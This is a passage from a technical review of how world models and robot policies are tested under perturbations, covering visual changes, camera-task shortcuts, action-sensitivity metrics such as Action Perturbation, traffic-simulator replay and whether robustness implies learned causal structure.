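The results in OGBench-Cube were different. The slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their original success rates under every change. LeWM still did fairly well when the cube's colour or size or the arm's colour changed, but a new floor colour or a five-degree camera turn brought its success rate close to the random policy's 48%. LeWM therefore failed with recoloured objects in one environment but not in the other, so robustness to colour needs to be reported for a specific scene and object.

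Nazirjonov and colleagues think the pretrained features are the main source of robustness, because the two models that use them did best. This is plausible, but apart from pretraining, LeWM differs from DINO-WM by compressing the image into one vector instead of keeping a vector for each patch. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train a patch-based encoder from scratch or compress pretrained features into one vector, then repeat the test.

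### When the change affects the physics

All three models failed on Push-T when the researchers changed an object's shape. Nazirjonov and colleagues point out that a new shape changes how the objects touch and move. A square block pushed at its corner doesn't turn like a T, so the correct prediction is different. The failure shows that the models can't predict an unfamiliar kind of contact, but it doesn't show that they relied on a nuisance variable.

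The same distinction applies to the other factors.

| Change | Effect on the image | Effect on the true outcome | What a good model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, lighting, background | Looks different | None | Give the same prediction |
| Shape, size | Looks different | Objects touch and move differently | Change its prediction to match |
| Mass, friction | Often none at first | Objects move differently | Adjust once it has seen some motion |
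| Noise, glare, occlusion | Loses information | None | Predict as well as the remaining information allows |

Friction shows why the third row is harder than the second. A block that leaves the pusher at speed $v$ slides a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At one metre per second it slides about 10 cm if $\mu = 0.5$ and about 20 cm if $\mu = 0.25$. Both blocks look identical before they move, so a model that receives a single image can't be right about both. A fair test has to let the model see earlier motion or tell it the friction, or else accept that some of the error is unavoidable.

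Mass doesn't appear in the formula for how far the block slides after leaving the pusher at a known speed, so it is a nuisance variable for that prediction. But it does affect the speed that a given force produces. Before calling a factor irrelevant, a researcher has to say which outcome the model is predicting and from what information. The software from Maes and colleagues can change mass, friction and gravity in some environments, but their Push-T table contains no such tests.

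### Ignoring the background or varying it

Two remedies for background changes are to make the model ignore the background and to train it on many backgrounds. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) compared them, starting from DINO-WM in both cases.

Their own method adds a small encoder that compresses each patch's 384 DINOv2 features to 32 numbers. They train it with an idea called bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they lead to equivalent futures. For two latent states $w$ and $w'$, with recorded actions $a$ and $a'$ and a predictor $T$, training reduces

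$$\left(\|w - w'\| - \gamma\,\|T(w, a) - T(w', a')\|\right)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two states differ only in their backgrounds, which puts them a distance $b$ apart both now and one step later. The expression is then $(1-\gamma)^2 b^2$, which is zero only if $b$ is zero. Training therefore pushes the encoder to drop the background.

However, any difference that lasts from one step to the next is treated the same way, including a real difference in position. Collapse would also bring the expression to zero, so Toso and colleagues add a term like VICReg's that requires the latent states to stay spread out. They found that the direction in which the pretrained features vary most mainly described the background and layout, so they exempt the leading direction from this requirement. In their plots, images of the same state still separated by background under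 the ordinary term, but grouped together better with the exemption.

The exemption may matter more than the bisimulation idea. Training used only the original background, so the loss never compared two backgrounds.

For the other remedy, they trained DINO-WM with new background colours and gradients in 40% of the data, keeping each background fixed within a trajectory. When a JEPA trains its own encoder, fixed backgrounds can lead the encoder to represent mainly the background, as in the moving-dot experiment. This can't happen to DINO-WM's encoder because it is frozen.

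They tested the models in PointMaze, where a ball has to roll to a goal, with 50 attempts per condition. Toso and colleagues report each loss as a share of the model's own original success. Converted back into success rates, in percent, the results are:

| Condition | DINO-WM | DINO-WM, varied backgrounds | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original background | 80 | 82 | 78 |
| Slight colour change | 72 | 82 | 80 |
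| Colour gradient | 60 | 82 | 76 |
| Large colour change | 56 | 68 | 86 |
| Large colour gradient | 48 | 64 | 78 |
| Moving coloured dots | 78 | 82 | 82 |

Training on varied backgrounds worked very well for mild changes and less well for large ones. Toso and colleagues note that the large gradient was outside the range used in training. Over the five changed conditions, JEPA-Bisim averages 80.4% and the model trained on varied backgrounds 75.6%, a difference of 12 successes in 250 attempts. This gap is too small to show which is better overall, although JEPA-Bisim's lead under the two large changes is more convincing. Someone who can predict the backgrounds the robot will encounter might do just as well by adding them to the training data.

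A second experiment, on Push-T with only 1,000 training samples, shows that relative drops in success can be misleading. On average, DINO-WM lost 47.6% of its original success rate and JEPA-Bisim lost 7.8%. But DINO-WM started at 48% and JEPA-Bisim at 36%, so DINO-WM was still slightly ahead after a slight colour change or a gradient, at about 38% compared with 36%. JEPA-Bisim was ahead under the three stronger changes and averaged 33% over all five, compared with 25% for DINO-WM.

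### Tying the task to the camera

In PointMaze and Push-T, the background never varied in the original training data, so it couldn't be correlated with anything. The failures on new backgrounds therefore show sensitivity to an unfamiliar scene rather than a learned spurious correlation.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that Xing and colleagues devised in 2025, in which the training data contain a spurious correlation between task and camera angle. The ten tasks come from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The training data show five tasks only from the left, at camera angles of 10 to 25 degrees, and the other five only from the right, at 55 to 70 degrees. At test time, the researchers swap the sides, placing the camera at 10 degrees for the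 tasks previously shown from the right and at 70 degrees for those previously shown from the left.

The robot has seen each task and each camera angle in training, but not in this combination. The test also measures the "shortcut degree", which is how often the robot carries out a task that was paired with the current camera view in training instead of the instructed task. Confusion about a new image alone would not be expected to make the robot favour those tasks.

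Like PerturBot, this test covers robot policies, so its failure rates don't apply to world models. But it shows how to distinguish a shortcut from other failures. Kim and colleagues compared their method, DILL, with several simpler policies. The figures are percentages.

| Policy | Training pairs | Unseen middle view | Swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68 | 22 | 0 | 73 |
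| Extra data with varied appearance | 82 | 10 | 2 | 69 |
| Extra data and prediction of ordinary video features | 76 | 24 | 0 | 65 |
| DILL | 66 | 62 | 58 | 5 |

With swapped views, the standard policy never completed the task it was given, and its shortcut degree was 0.73. With a new middle view, which had never been paired with either group of tasks, success fell to 22%. An unfamiliar view therefore reduces success by itself, but swapping two familiar views reduced it more.

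Extra data with varied appearance improved success on the training pairs but barely reduced the shortcut. Those data came from other robot datasets, and the LIBERO data still linked each task to one side. Additional data have to break the correlation that causes the problem. Varied backgrounds helped in PointMaze because the researchers varied them in the task itself.

The third policy is the most relevant to world models because it also learns to predict features of future video. Its shortcut degree was still 65%. Future images from the left camera share that camera's view, so a policy can predict them well while keeping all the information about the camera. DILL changes the prediction target. It first trains one encoder to give matching outputs for the same clip under different views, lighting and noise, and another to describe the view itself. The policy must then predict the first encoder's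 output for future video.

DILL succeeded in 58% of the swapped trials with a shortcut degree of 5%, so most of its failures were of other kinds. On a real robot, where target colours and camera views were correlated in training, it followed instructions in 80.2% of swapped trials, while the standard policy did so in 29.7%. Invariance can lower performance, though. A version of DILL without the future prediction had the lowest shortcut degree, 3%, but succeeded on only 50% of the training pairs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a visual cue may be spurious in one setting and useful in another.

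A researcher could adapt the design to a world model by tying a block's colour to its mass. Suppose red blocks are always heavy and blue blocks always light in training, and the researcher swaps the colours at test time. A model that relies on colour would predict that a red block, which is now light, will barely move when pushed. This is a reasonable guess before the first push, because colour is the only clue to the mass. If the model still makes the same prediction after observing several pushes, colour is overriding the evidence from those pushes.

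### Corrupted sensors

Gaussian noise, glare, camera jitter and occlusion can hide information that the model needs, so even a model that uses only the true causes may do worse when they are added. Like a new background, they change the image without changing the physics, but a new background normally leaves the disc and block visible.

In the gauge example, the outcome equals the push $s_1$, and the gauge reading $s_2$ happens to match it. If we add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the model's reading of the push but not to the gauge, the correct predictor, with weights (1, 0), now has an error of $\sigma^2$. The predictor that uses only the gauge, with weights (0, 1), still has an error of zero. This test alone would therefore make the predictor that depends entirely on a spurious correlation look more robust than the correct one.

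Some of the correct predictor's loss is unavoidable. Using only the noisy push reading, the best possible predictor multiplies it by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ and has an error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ this is 0.5, while the correct predictor's error is 1. Half of that error comes from lost information, the other half arises because the predictor never learned to give a noisy sensor less weight, and neither half involves a nuisance variable.

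Noise makes every pixel less reliable, but averaging over nearby pixels or several frames can recover some of the signal. Glare and occlusion remove part of the image entirely. A world model may still be able to predict where a covered object is if it stores information from earlier frames, but not if it receives only the current image. Jitter may remove very little, but it makes still objects appear to move, which is a problem for a model that estimates velocity from successive frames.

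Maes and colleagues added solid squares, which they called visual distractors, at random places in the Push-T image. All the models they tested coped with a few squares but got worse rapidly as the number grew. The test mixes distraction with lost information, because a square can land on the block and hide it, and this becomes more likely with every square added. A researcher could separate the two effects by placing the same number of squares only where they cover nothing important.

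Comparing two models on the same corrupted images can show how much usable information the images still contain. Kim and colleagues tested policies on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and sensor noise. Under sensor noise, the success rate of a policy with standard training and extra varied data fell from 82.0% to 6.3%. DILL, with the same policy architecture and extra data, fell only from 81.6% to 68.7%. The noisy images must therefore have contained enough information to succeed in more than two thirds of the attempts, so missing information can't explain most of the first policy's loss. A spurious correlation is also unlikely to explain it, because the LIBERO training data did not pair noise with particular tasks.

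## Changing the action while the state stays fixed

A planner runs the model on thousands of different action sequences from the same current scene, and its choice depends on how the predictions differ. Researchers measure this difference as action sensitivity, which is how much a model's prediction changes when the action changes and the state stays the same. Changing colours, backgrounds or cameras doesn't measure it.

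### How a model can do without the action

An expert chooses actions based on the state, so the state nearly determines the action in expert data. A model can therefore predict what usually happens next from the state alone, and the action input adds very little.

Suppose a robot moves a block along a rail, and $x$ is the block's position relative to the target. An action $a$ moves the block by exactly $a$, so its next position is $x + a$. The expert always removes half of the remaining distance, apart from a small random wobble $e$, so $a = -x/2 + e$. In the expert's log, the next position is therefore $x/2 + e$. Now consider predictors of the form

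$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \frac{1+\beta}{2}\,x_t + \beta\, a_t.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the true rule. With $\beta = 0$ the predictor ignores the action and always predicts that the block will end up halfway to the target. The mean squared error on the expert's log is $(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$. If the standard deviation is 1 for the positions and 0.05 for the wobble, the predictor that ignores the action has an error of 0.0025 and explains 99% of the variation in the next position. But it is useless for planning, because from a given state it predicts the same next position for every action. If the expert had no wobble, every value of $\beta$ would fit the log perfectly.

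Nam and colleagues describe the general case. Let $T(s, a)$ be the true next state and $\pi(s)$ the action the expert takes in state $s$. The predictor

$$\hat{T}(s, a) = T(s, \pi(s))$$

makes no errors on the expert's data, although it never uses the action it receives. It can't be right about other actions too, because it gives one answer for all of them, while different actions usually lead to different states. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that demonstrations do not identify the effects of actions the demonstrator never takes.

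Masking wouldn't prevent this shortcut. The block's next position depends on both its current position and the action, so a correct mask keeps both. The model wrongly attributes the action's effect to the position.

Push-T is a more realistic example. When the disc is far from the block, the expert nearly always moves it towards the block. A model can learn that the disc approaches the block, rather than that it goes where the action sends it. Nam and colleagues found that a model trained on Push-T did poorly at Avoid-T, a task in which the disc has to reach a corner without touching the block. Avoid-T needs only ordinary movement across the canvas, which is plentiful in the training data.

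### Comparing two futures from one state

Chu and colleagues call the basic protocol counterfactual divergence testing. The researcher starts the model twice from the same state, with two action sequences that differ at a single step, and checks whether the predicted futures diverge in a way that matters for the task. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that both futures must share hidden circumstances, since otherwise the difference between them may not come from the action.

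Chu and colleagues propose two measures. The action sensitivity ratio is the fraction of action changes that produce a detectable change in the outcome. The counterfactual outcome divergence is the size of the difference in the task-relevant variables divided by the size of the change in the action.

In the rail example, changing the action by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $\beta\delta$, so the divergence is $|\beta|$. The predictor that ignores the action scores 0 on both measures. The correct predictor has a divergence of 1, but a predictor with $\beta = 3$, which overestimates the effect of every action by a factor of three, has a divergence of 3, so a higher score is not always better. The best sensitivity ratio isn't always 1 either, because some changes of action have no real effect on the task. For example, changing how hard a gripper closes on empty air doesn't move the cube.

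Researchers can use these measures to show that a model ignores its actions, but they also need the true response to show that it responds correctly. In a preprint survey that has not been peer reviewed, Chu and colleagues say that benchmarks test sensitivity to actions much less often than they test whether long predictions stay coherent or obey physical laws.

### The Action Perturbation metric

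Gaggar and colleagues take the true response from a simulator. They run the simulator from a state $s$ with the original actions, reset it to $s$, and run it again with the first action changed from $a$ to $a + \delta$. Later actions are the same in both runs. They then do the same with the model. Write $f$ for the simulator's outcome and $\hat{f}$ for the model's. The true and predicted responses are

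$$\Delta = f(s, a + \delta) - f(s, a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \hat{f}(s, a + \delta) - \hat{f}(s, a),$$

and the Action Perturbation score is the error in the predicted response relative to the size of the true one:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{\|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

A constant error in the predicted state cancels in the subtraction, just as the gauge's contribution did for the (1, 0.1) predictor. A model that always places a cube 5 cm too far to the left can therefore still score 0. Over one step, an error that depends only on the starting state also cancels, because both runs start from the same state. Over several steps, the runs pass through different states, so the errors cancel completely only in special cases, such as a constant error in a linear system.

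If the model ignores the changed action, $\hat{\Delta}$ is 0 and the score is $\|{-\Delta}\| / \|\Delta\| = 1$. Other errors can also give a score of 1, so that score doesn't prove that the model ignored the action. If the predicted response points in the right direction but is $c$ times the true size, the score is $|c - 1|$, which is 1 when the response is twice the true size. The score is also 1 when the predicted response is the right size but 60 degrees off in direction.

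Scores above 1 mean that the model would have done better to predict no response. They occur when the model predicts a response more than twice the true size, or movement in a badly wrong direction. Gaggar and colleagues attribute most of their scores above 1 to predicted responses that were typically two to five times too large. The rail example shows how a model might come to overreact, since the predictor with $\beta = 3$ has a score of 2 but still explains 96% of the variation in the expert's log.

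To combine many tests, Gaggar and colleagues weight each score by the size of the true response. The weights cancel the individual denominators, leaving

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{\sum_i \|\hat{\Delta}_i - \Delta_i\|}{\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|}.$$

The overall score is the total error divided by the total true response, which weights each test's relative error by the size of its true response. In an unweighted average, a few tests in which the action barely mattered could dominate, because their errors are divided by true responses close to zero.

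### Three sets of training data

Gaggar and colleagues applied the metric to TD-MPC2, the model that did badly with expert recordings in the Push-T comparison. They started from released versions for two simulated tasks. In Push, a robot pushes a cube to a goal region, and in Peg it inserts a peg into the side of a box. They froze everything except the dynamics predictor and retrained that part on one of three datasets, each with 100,000 interactions:

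- expert demonstrations;
- expert demonstrations with Gaussian noise of varying strength added to each action;
- movements over a uniform grid of the workspace, without regard to the task.

The test used 50 trajectories from the original TD-MPC2 agent on each task. It perturbed the action in eight random directions at each of 86 points along every trajectory, which makes 34,400 comparisons per task.

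TD-MPC2's latent state has 512 numbers, so the researchers used a linear probe to convert it into seven physical quantities: the positions of the robot's hand and the object, and the opening of the gripper. The probe also makes errors. To estimate their effect, the researchers encoded the simulator's real future observations and passed them through the same probe, without using the predictor. They call the resulting score the probe floor, though a predictor can score below it if its errors happen to offset the probe's. At one setting in Push, the predictor trained on expert data scored 0.41 and the floor was 0.44.

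The table gives results for a perturbation of size 0.2. Lower is better throughout.

| Task and steps ahead | State error, expert | State error, noisy expert | AP, expert | AP, noisy expert | AP, grid | Probe floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, 1 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| Push, 5 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 2.28 | 0.37 |
| Push, 10 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.97 | 1.31 | 3.65 | 0.37 |
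| Peg, 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Peg, 5 | 0.154 | 0.120 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 0.19 |
| Peg, 10 | 0.342 | 0.254 | 2.23 | 1.43 | 1.98 | 0.20 |

In their main result, Gaggar and colleagues report that noisy expert data improved the prediction of action effects at five steps by about 16% on Push and 48% on Peg, with similar state error. Their own figures show improvements of about 14% and 46% for the perturbation size they specify, and match the reported 16% and 48% only for larger perturbations. But state error at five steps was also lower with the noisy data, by 15% on Push and 22% on Peg, so part of the gain could come from a predictor that was better overall.

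Peg at one step is a cleaner comparison because the two predictors had the same state error, 0.025. The one trained on noisy data had a much lower AP score, 0.65 compared with 0.89. The rail example suggests why noise could help. If the expert's wobble had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the training error from ignoring the action would be a hundred times larger.

Noise didn't always help, though. On Push, the predictor trained on noisy data scored 1.31 at one step, worse than it would have scored by ignoring the perturbation. Gaggar and colleagues suspect that it overpredicted the effects of small perturbations, but that can't be the whole explanation, because its score stayed between 1.31 and 1.36 when they made the perturbation up to ten times larger. The probe floor on Push was high, at 0.58, so the one-step scores there are the least trustworthy in the table. At ten steps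 this predictor again scored worse than the one trained on plain expert data, even though its state error was lower.

The grid data did worst in most comparisons. Actions should depend less on the state in grid data than in expert data, so weakening that link evidently isn't enough. The researchers think the grid data were too thinly spread, and the test trajectories came from an agent trying to complete the task.

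This workshop study tests only one model on two tasks. Its metric requires resetting the environment to exactly the same state before each alternative action, which limits it to simulators. Gaggar and colleagues leave open how closely the score relates to planning success.

### AnyGoal and the places where sensitivity falls

AnyGoal, Nam and colleagues' benchmark of unusual state-action pairings, turns four standard simulated tasks into eight new ones, including Avoid-T. The models train only on expert data from the original tasks.

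To find out whether models were ignoring their actions, Nam and colleagues took recorded states and replaced the recorded action $a$ with each action $a'$ from a fixed set $\mathcal{A}$. They measured

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} \|\phi(s, a) - \phi(s, a')\|,$$

where $\phi$ is the model's internal representation of its prediction. They made these measurements inside LeWM, after each block of the predictor, and averaged them across the blocks.

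In the simplest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms, the fixed set is a three-by-three grid of movements. Choosing actions for the peg-insertion task was harder because each action consists of five motor commands, and equal steps in those commands do not move the hand equal distances. The researchers tried recorded actions from a typical state and kept nine that moved the hand to roughly evenly spaced points. They excluded any actions that were unusual in the training data.

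Sensitivity fell in the regions where the goal most constrained what the expert did. In Push-T, this happened where the expert approaches the block, and in the peg task, where the expert carries the peg towards its target. In a task with a cube, vertical actions were common when the gripper was low, and in the two-room task the expert favoured movement towards the passage between the rooms. We would expect this pattern if the model had partly learned to continue the expert's usual behaviour.

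Nam and colleagues warn that low sensitivity does not necessarily mean a wrong prediction. Their formula does not include the environment's true response, so low sensitivity can mean either that the model ignores the action or that the action has little effect in the environment. An agent pressed against a wall stays put whether it pushes gently or hard, so a correct model should be insensitive to the action there.

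The score also depends on which action the expert took. In the environment with two rooms, a model that responds equally strongly to actions everywhere would score about 50% higher in a state where the expert moved at full speed in both directions than in one where it stood still. The full-speed action is at a corner of the grid, at an average distance of 1.64 from the nine alternatives, while standing still is at the centre, at an average distance of 1.07. Dividing each difference by the size of the change in the action, as Chu and colleagues do, would reduce this effect.

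This test needs only the model and a recorded state, so a researcher can run it on data from a real robot. If a simulator is available, the researcher can then use it to check the regions where sensitivity falls.

AnyGoal's other results suggest that expert data don't always lead to the shortcut. Nam and colleagues also trained predictors on the true state variables instead of images, using the same expert behaviour, with the same link between state and action. On new tasks that involved only free movement, including Avoid-T, a planner using these predictors did at least as well as on the original tasks. The image-based model's failure on Avoid-T therefore probably also involved its encoder.

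When the new tasks required contact with an object, even the predictors with true state variables did worse, and their prediction errors were often ten to a thousand times larger. The effect of a push depends on exactly where the robot touches the object, so experience with the same push elsewhere is less useful.

### Taking one car out of the simulator's control

Self-driving car companies use world models as traffic simulators. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge ranks these models by a realism score that combines nine measures, including speed, distance to other objects and collisions. In the usual test, the model controls every vehicle. But to train a driving policy in the simulator, a developer has to let that policy control one of the cars.

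*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi et al., 2025) made that car replay its recorded path while the model continued to drive the other vehicles. In one scene, the model had originally driven the car through an intersection where the real driver had stopped for a yellow light. When the replayed car stopped there, the simulated car behind it didn't react and hit it. A policy trained in that simulator could learn not to stop at yellow lights.

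The researchers call a simulation "confused" if its realism score falls by more than 0.05 when the car replays its path. They compute the change with and without the car included in the score, and a drop that large in either version is enough. Including the car can hide other vehicles' mistakes, because its replayed motion is perfectly realistic by definition, but excluding it can hide a collision with it.

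| Model | Realism score | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |

GUMP is more realistic than TrafficBots when each controls all the traffic, but a replayed car disrupts GUMP's predictions more than twice as often. SMART does best on both measures, which Schofield and colleagues attribute to its training. GUMP and TrafficBots trained by predicting forward from their own earlier predictions for every vehicle, so their training included few cases where a car departed from those predictions. SMART trained on recorded histories instead.

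They tested this explanation with a method they call control dropout. During training, each vehicle had a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of the model's prediction. For TrafficBots, the share of confused scenes fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, while its realism score barely changed, from 0.662 to 0.655.

The official score covers only some of the vehicles in the scene, so it can also miss the ones that matter most. A follower matters more than a vehicle two streets away because it has to respond when the car in front brakes. For TrafficBots, replaying the car's path shifted the realism score by an average of 0.025 over the officially scored vehicles and 0.042 over the vehicles that influenced the car's driving.

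Replay is useful because the recording shows how real drivers behaved around that path. However, it tests only one alternative per scene, always one that a real driver chose. A policy in training may brake for no reason or swerve between lanes, and no recording shows how surrounding drivers would have responded.

### When the robot misses

Researchers who work with real robots also can't return a gripper, a table and several pieces of fruit to exactly the same state to try another action. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses recordings of robots and human hands. It gives a model the first image and the complete sequence of actions from a recording, then compares the video the model generates with the real one.

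The 335 test episodes cover picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In the episodes that people performed or controlled, about 40% of the attempts fail. Failures matter because a missed grasp and a successful one may involve very similar actions, and a model that has learned the usual outcome will predict success for both. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the model generates a video of the gripper picking it up.

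Duan and colleagues tested seven models and found that a predicted video could reproduce the robot arm's movement accurately but still show the object incorrectly. A sensitivity score for the whole image would miss this error, because the arm responds to the action. The benchmark therefore scores the outcome of each attempt separately, for example by checking whether the fruit is in the gripper at the end.

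WorldOracle doesn't change the actions, so a wrong prediction could mean either that the model ignored the small error in the gripper's position or that it registered the error but predicted the contact badly. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a video model showed a robot cleanly lifting a milk carton even though the instruction specified that the lift fails. The paper attributes this to training on mostly successful attempts, and reports that models also ignore changes to the action that should cause failure. It calls this tendency optimism bias.

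In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, left the actions unchanged up to a chosen moment, and then introduced an error, such as overshooting the object, gripping too weakly or letting go too early. They ran each altered sequence in the simulator to check whether it failed. Many still succeeded. In one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, 1,196 altered sequences succeeded and 484 failed.

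They then used a released robot model, Cosmos Policy, to predict how successful each sequence would be, counting any value above 0.5 as predicted success. It predicted success for 79% of the sequences that failed, and gave them almost the same average value as the successful ones. Given one success and one failure at random, it ranked the success higher 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the same model completed 98.4% of these tasks when it controlled the robot, so a policy's high success rate doesn't show that it can recognise bad actions.

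Xu and colleagues retrained the model on altered sequences and their verified outcomes. The share of failures it mistook for successes fell to 30%, compared with 80% for a model given the same amount of extra training on the original data. It now ranked the success higher 74% of the time, but it mistook more successes for failures, 38% compared with 31%. With the same number of failures in the training data, altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the values for successes and failures, while ordinary failures by the robot's own policy produced a gap of only 0.014.

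They also tried the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. A real arm can't repeat its starting state exactly, but a test based only on task success can tolerate small differences. For a video model trained further only on successes, 27 of 30 predictions for failed sequences looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure. After training with altered sequences, the count fell to 10 of 30 for one model and 12 of 30 for another.

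Xu and colleagues' results on the LIBERO-10 tasks show why a low rate of false successes isn't enough. The released model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failed sequences, compared with 79% on LIBERO-Goal, but it also predicted failure for 99.7% of the sequences that succeeded.

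## What lost accuracy says about learned structure

The accuracy a model loses in a perturbation test does not by itself show whether the model has learned the environment's causal structure. Researchers often take a large loss to mean that it has not and a small loss to mean that it has, but earlier examples contradict both inferences. Hwang and colleagues gave one model the true overall graph, and it still lost more than half of its accuracy when two objects were noisy. The predictor that always outputs zero loses no accuracy when the gauge changes, although it has learned no structure.

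We can infer learned structure from robustness if the perturbations are varied enough and the model performs well under all of them. Richens and Everitt proved a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024).

### Coping with every shift

Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff $U$, which depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. A shift changes how the environment generates those variables. The agent knows which shift $k$ has occurred and can use a different policy $\pi_k$ for each. Its regret is the expected payoff it gives up by not using the best policy, and this must be at most $\delta$ under every shift:

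$$\mathbb{E}_k[U \mid \pi_k] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_k[U \mid \pi] - \delta.$$

The family of shifts must include every local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with some function of that value, such as a constant. It must also include every mixture of these interventions, in which chance decides which one applies. The best decision must differ between some of the shifts, since otherwise the agent could do well while knowing nothing about the environment. The decision must not affect the environmental variables that determine the payoff, just as a bet on the weather doesn't change the weather.

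Under these conditions, and for almost all environments, the agent's policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the payoff. For small $\delta$, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$. If the agent has no regret, the reconstruction is exact.

The proof uses the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose we want to know the probability $p$ that a push opens door A, and the agent wins 1 if it bets correctly on whether the door will open. The door gets a push with probability $q$ and is otherwise held shut, so it opens with probability $qp$. An agent with no regret bets on "shut" when $qp$ is below one half and on "open" when it is above. If it switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. If $p$ is below one half, we mix the push with holding the door open instead. Repeating this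 with the clock at three and at nine shows whether the clock affects the door.

If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch a little early or late. A wrong bet has a regret of $|2qp - 1|$, so the switch could come anywhere from $q = 0.594$ to $q = 0.656$, and we could conclude only that $p$ is between 0.76 and 0.84.

A finite set of perturbations doesn't give this precision. If we try only $q = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$, the agent bets on "shut", "shut" and "open", which shows only that $p$ is at least one half. More values of $q$ narrow the range but never reduce it to a single value. A model may also do well on ten perturbations because its training data included those ten, and then fail on an eleventh.

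Robots that plan also violate the theorem's condition on decisions, because their actions change the state that determines success. The theorem is about regret, whereas most perturbation tests measure prediction error.

The theorem also doesn't let us conclude from a single failure that an agent lacks a causal model. An agent without one must have high regret under some shift in the family, but an agent with one may still fail because it plans badly or doesn't know what has changed. The theorem doesn't require the agent to store a graph either, so a network without a mask could satisfy it.

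Accuracy on recorded data is weaker evidence of learned structure than robustness to a few perturbations, because a predictor can fit the data while ignoring the action, as in the rail example. Kim (2026) notes in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that closing the gap between fitting the data and capturing the action's effect takes interventions or additional assumptions.

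### Better graphs and better predictions

If learning the right graph makes a world model robust, models with more accurate graphs should make smaller errors under a shift. Jasorsi Ghosh tested this prediction in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, a July 2026 preprint.

The study uses three simulated tasks with several agents. They have to open a red door and then a blue one, reach goals without colliding, or pass each other in a corridor where one agent must back into a notch. To generate the data, Ghosh mixed expert actions with random ones:

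$$P^{\sigma}(a \mid s) = (1-\sigma)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) + \sigma\,\zeta(a),$$

where $\zeta$ is a random generator that ignores the state. With $\sigma = 0$ every action comes from the expert, and with $\sigma = 0.99$ nearly all are random.

An algorithm then estimated a causal graph from each dataset. Ghosh trained six kinds of model. Five received the graph, usually as a mask that gives less weight to inputs without significant links, and the sixth was a dense model without it. In total, Ghosh trained 1,240 models on 295 datasets. The hardest test measured the models' errors when the agents followed an adversarial policy, far from the behaviour in the demonstrations.

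Within groups of comparable models, graph error and prediction error had a rank correlation of +0.59, so better graphs went with better predictions. But the correlation was +0.69 for the dense model, which never received a graph. When all the environments were pooled, models with worse graphs had smaller prediction errors, but this is an artefact of the large differences between environments in number of variables and error size.

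The randomness of the actions, $\sigma$, probably explains why graph error and prediction error rose together. More random actions made the graph easier to recover and gave the models better training data. In the rail example, too, a predictor that ignored the expert's actions lost more accuracy when those actions wobbled more. The correlation of $\sigma$ with graph error was −0.75, and with prediction error −0.48. When Ghosh held $\sigma$ fixed, the correlation between the two errors fell from +0.59 to −0.01. In matched comparisons with the dense model, three kinds of model with a graph were not significantly better, and a fourth was worse.

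The statistics have some loose ends. The preprint says that each group already contained a single value of $\sigma$, in which case holding $\sigma$ fixed should have changed nothing. The groups probably mixed several values. The three correlations also don't produce the reported drop when we put them into the usual formula for a partial correlation:

$$\frac{0.59 - (-0.75)(-0.48)}{\sqrt{(1-0.75^2)(1-0.48^2)}} \approx 0.40.$$

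They may come from different groupings of the data. Fixing $\sigma$ also removes much of the variation in graph quality, which makes a small effect harder to detect. The dense model's correlation avoids these problems and is the most convincing evidence that graph quality wasn't responsible.

It is weaker evidence against masks in general, because this mask blocked few inputs. In the two-door task it left 21 or 22 of 29 inputs open at every value of $\sigma$. The mask also opens or closes an input for all predictions at once, while Wang and colleagues' model has a separate mask for each predicted variable. In a room with two doors, a mask like Ghosh's has to let door B's angle through for the model to predict door B, so it can't hide that angle from the prediction of door A.

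Deliberately corrupted masks raised the median error by a factor of 1.16 to 17.9, depending on the environment, with the largest increases at high $\sigma$.

### Two claims about new layouts

The preprint's main text reports that the mask helps when the layout changes, and gives the masked model's error as 0.53 times the dense model's. Appendix Z.4 uses different measurements and reports no benefit from the mask when the layout changes.

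For Appendix Z.4, Ghosh ran the trained models on seven altered layouts without retraining them. The ratio of the masked model's error to the dense model's stayed around 1 at every value of $\sigma$ and showed no trend.

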